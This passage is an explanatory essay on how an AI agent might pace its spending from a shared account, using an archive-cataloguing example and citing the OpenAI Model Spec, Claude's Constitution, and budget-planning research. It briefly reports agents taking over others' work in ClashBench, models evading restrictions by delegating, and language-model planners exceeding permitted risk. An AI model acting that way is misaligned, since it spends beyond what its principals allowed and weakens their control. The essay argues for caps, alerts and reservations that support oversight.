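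Mowshowitz quotes a new rule that the model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. An agent that suspects the archive is a test environment should therefore still limit its load on the file server. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. If a request is unclear, the model should cover the likely meanings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative.

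The same version warns models not to be too confident in their own inferences. A model may predict what a user would decide on reflection, but it shouldn't treat the prediction "as a decision the user has already made". The archive agent's "probably a quarter" is such a prediction. The agent may use it to plan, as long as the director can see and change it.

Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which emphasizes character and virtue. A model trained this way would presumably set its pace by considering how a responsible colleague would treat a shared account. But responsible colleagues could still disagree about whether $3,000 should last a month or a quarter.

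These principles support slowing down when others may suffer and asking when a guess could go badly wrong, but none of them specifies how fast an agent should use a shared resource. The agent still has to judge how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

### A notice the director can act on

When an answer isn't worth an interruption, or the director is away, the agent can state its assumption in a notice and carry on. Unlike the assistant in the business-trip example from OpenAI (2025), it doesn't wait for approval. The director needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong. If there is an even chance that the director reads the notice and corrects a mistake, the notice is worth up to half the $180.

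Suppose the agent starts on 1 March. Its notice might read:

> I'm assuming the $3,000 should last until 29 May, because nobody has said how long it should last and earlier credits lasted about a quarter. I'll spend about $23 a day, which covers the new pages and roughly 170 old ones. With staff use included, the account should run out that day. If you want to change this, you can reply with an end date or a daily amount.

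The end date comes first because it is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and the reason for it lets the director see what the agent has misunderstood. The daily amount and page count show what the assumption means in practice, so a director who expected the backlog to be finished by summer will notice at once that 170 pages a day is too slow.

Calculating when the money will run out can also expose an error in the plan. The even pace of $33 a day ignores what the staff use. If they spend $10 a day from the same account, it will be empty after 69 days, on about 8 May. To make the credit last until 29 May, the agent has to leave $900 for the staff and slow its own spending to $23 a day. It should calculate the run-out date from the account balance rather than from its own spending, and send another notice if the date moves by more than, say, a week.

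The director may not have read the notice, so the agent shouldn't treat silence as approval. It should keep treating the date as its own assumption, and ask directly before doing anything that would have serious consequences if the date were wrong.

The director may also want something the budget can't cover. Dev and colleagues replaced a plain "no plan" in their travel system with the smallest single change that would make a plan possible, such as more money, fewer days or another month. The system runs each option first and offers only those that work. The old answer, which only suggested a larger budget, covered 62% of the kinds of change that would have worked, and the new one covered them all. More than half the answers offered all three kinds of change when the budget was 5% below the minimum, but two thirds could offer only more money when it was 30% below.

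This would make a refusal more useful in the archive example. Cataloguing the whole backlog and 90 days of new pages costs $5,800. The agent could tell the director that the plan needs another $2,800, or that on the current budget it could catalogue all the new pages and leave 140,000 old ones uncatalogued. It shouldn't suggest skipping the new pages instead, because the backlog alone costs $4,000, which is still over budget.

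### Daily caps and alerts

A principal can't rely on the agent's judgement alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In ClashBench, a request to protect existing work lowered takeovers by only about 6 percentage points. The principal therefore has good reason to put some limits into software the agent can't change.

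The simplest safeguard is a daily cap: the provider or the archive's own software refuses any payment that would take the day's total above a set amount. The archive can then lose at most the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. With a cap of $100, a mistake at the start of a four-day weekend costs at most $400.

But an agent can stay within the cap and still work at a bad pace. It could catalogue nothing, or it could spend exactly $100 every day and empty the account in 30 days when the credit had to last 90. If the director lowers the cap to $33, the agent alone can't use up the credit early, but it also can't handle a delivery of 3,000 pages, which costs $60, on the day it arrives. A cap of about three times the intended pace leaves room for busy days and still limits the damage from a fault, but the agent then needs a separate, lower target.

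An alert for any day on which spending exceeds twice the planned pace can catch overspending much earlier than the half-budget alert many people would set. At $100 a day, the daily alert would go off on the first day. The half-budget alert would go off on day 15, when a credit meant to last a quarter should still have $2,500 left. Both alerts depend on somebody reading them in time. At the agent's top speed, the half-budget alert would arrive after 75 minutes, and the other half would be gone 75 minutes later. Adding a daily cap would limit the spending if nobody reads the alert until morning.

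A cap should also cover any agents that the first one starts. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Model Spec, models should not get around a restriction by delegating. The archive's software can enforce this by counting every agent's usage toward the same cap.

### Several agents on one account

Separate caps can fail when several agents share an account. If five departments each run an agent with a cap of $100 a day, the agents can spend $500 a day without any of them exceeding its cap. Checking the balance before each job doesn't solve this. Suppose the account has $100 left and two agents have jobs that cost up to $60 and $45. If both check at the same moment, both see enough money and start, and together they may spend $105.

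A reservation prevents this. Before starting a job, an agent reserves the most the job could cost, and the software checks the balance and makes the reservation in a single step. The first agent reserves $60, so the second sees only $40 and has to wait. If the first job costs $52, the unused $8 returns to the account and the second agent can reserve its $45. Dev and colleagues trace the idea to the escrow method in databases, which reserves part of a shared total so that transactions don't block each other. For agents, reservations should also expire, or an agent that crashes will lock up money indefinitely.

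Dividing the money in advance is simpler but less reliable, because nobody would know the right shares for a new trip beforehand. In Dev and colleagues' system, one program plans the itinerary, another chooses flights and hotels, and both spend the traveller's money. When each program did its part in turn, the plan broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the budgeted requests for which a workable plan existed. The researchers also tried reserving a fixed share of the money for attractions. With budgets at or just above the minimum, reserving 5% led to a broken limit in 1% of requests, and reserving 30% did so in 43%.

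Agents also need to calculate a margin for uncertainty in the total cost. Suppose two jobs each cost $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $10 and a normal distribution. An agent needs about $63 to be 90% sure of covering one job, so two agents that reserve separately set aside $126. If the costs are unrelated, $118 covers both jobs with the same confidence, because a high cost on one is often offset by a low cost on the other. If the costs have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on how dense the handwriting is, the jobs need $122. Agents that reserve separately therefore set aside money that a colleague could have used, while an agent that wrongly treats the costs as unrelated sets aside too little.

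Dev and colleagues found that both errors were large. Their rule allowed each plan at most a 10% chance of exceeding the budget. With a separate margin for every kind of cost, their system produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when it calculated one margin for the total. When it treated the costs as unrelated, 92% of its plans exceeded the permitted risk.

Language models given the same tools and rule did poorly too. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon exceeded the permitted risk in 15% to 30% of their plans. Most of these plans exceeded it only slightly, and 54% of all the agents' plans had a risk between 9% and 11%. The agents had seen the estimated risk of each option and planned right up to the limit.

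Planning that close to a limit is dangerous. If an agent compares many plans on one set of simulated prices and takes the best that fits, it tends to pick one that happened to do well on those prices. Without a further check, 22% of the plans from Dev and colleagues' own system exceeded the permitted risk on new prices. Testing each plan on a fresh set of simulated prices before releasing it removed the problem without reducing the number of requests that got a plan. The same test would have rejected most of the language models' plans, leaving a valid plan for only 32% to 41% of the requests for which one existed.

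Agents don't need to coordinate every purchase. In the travel system, some shared limit was at risk in 88% of requests when the budget was 10% above the minimum, but in only 20% when it was 50% above. The departments' agents could likewise make small purchases freely while the account is nearly full, and start reserving money once the jobs in progress might use up what is left.

A margin or second check doesn't help if the cost estimates are wrong. When Dev and colleagues made real prices vary 25% more than their system assumed, only 0.7% of its plans stayed within the permitted risk. They recommend correcting the estimates from actual costs rather than just widening the margin. In the archive, that means comparing the 2-cent estimate with what the provider charged for each finished batch, since pages of dense handwriting may cost more.
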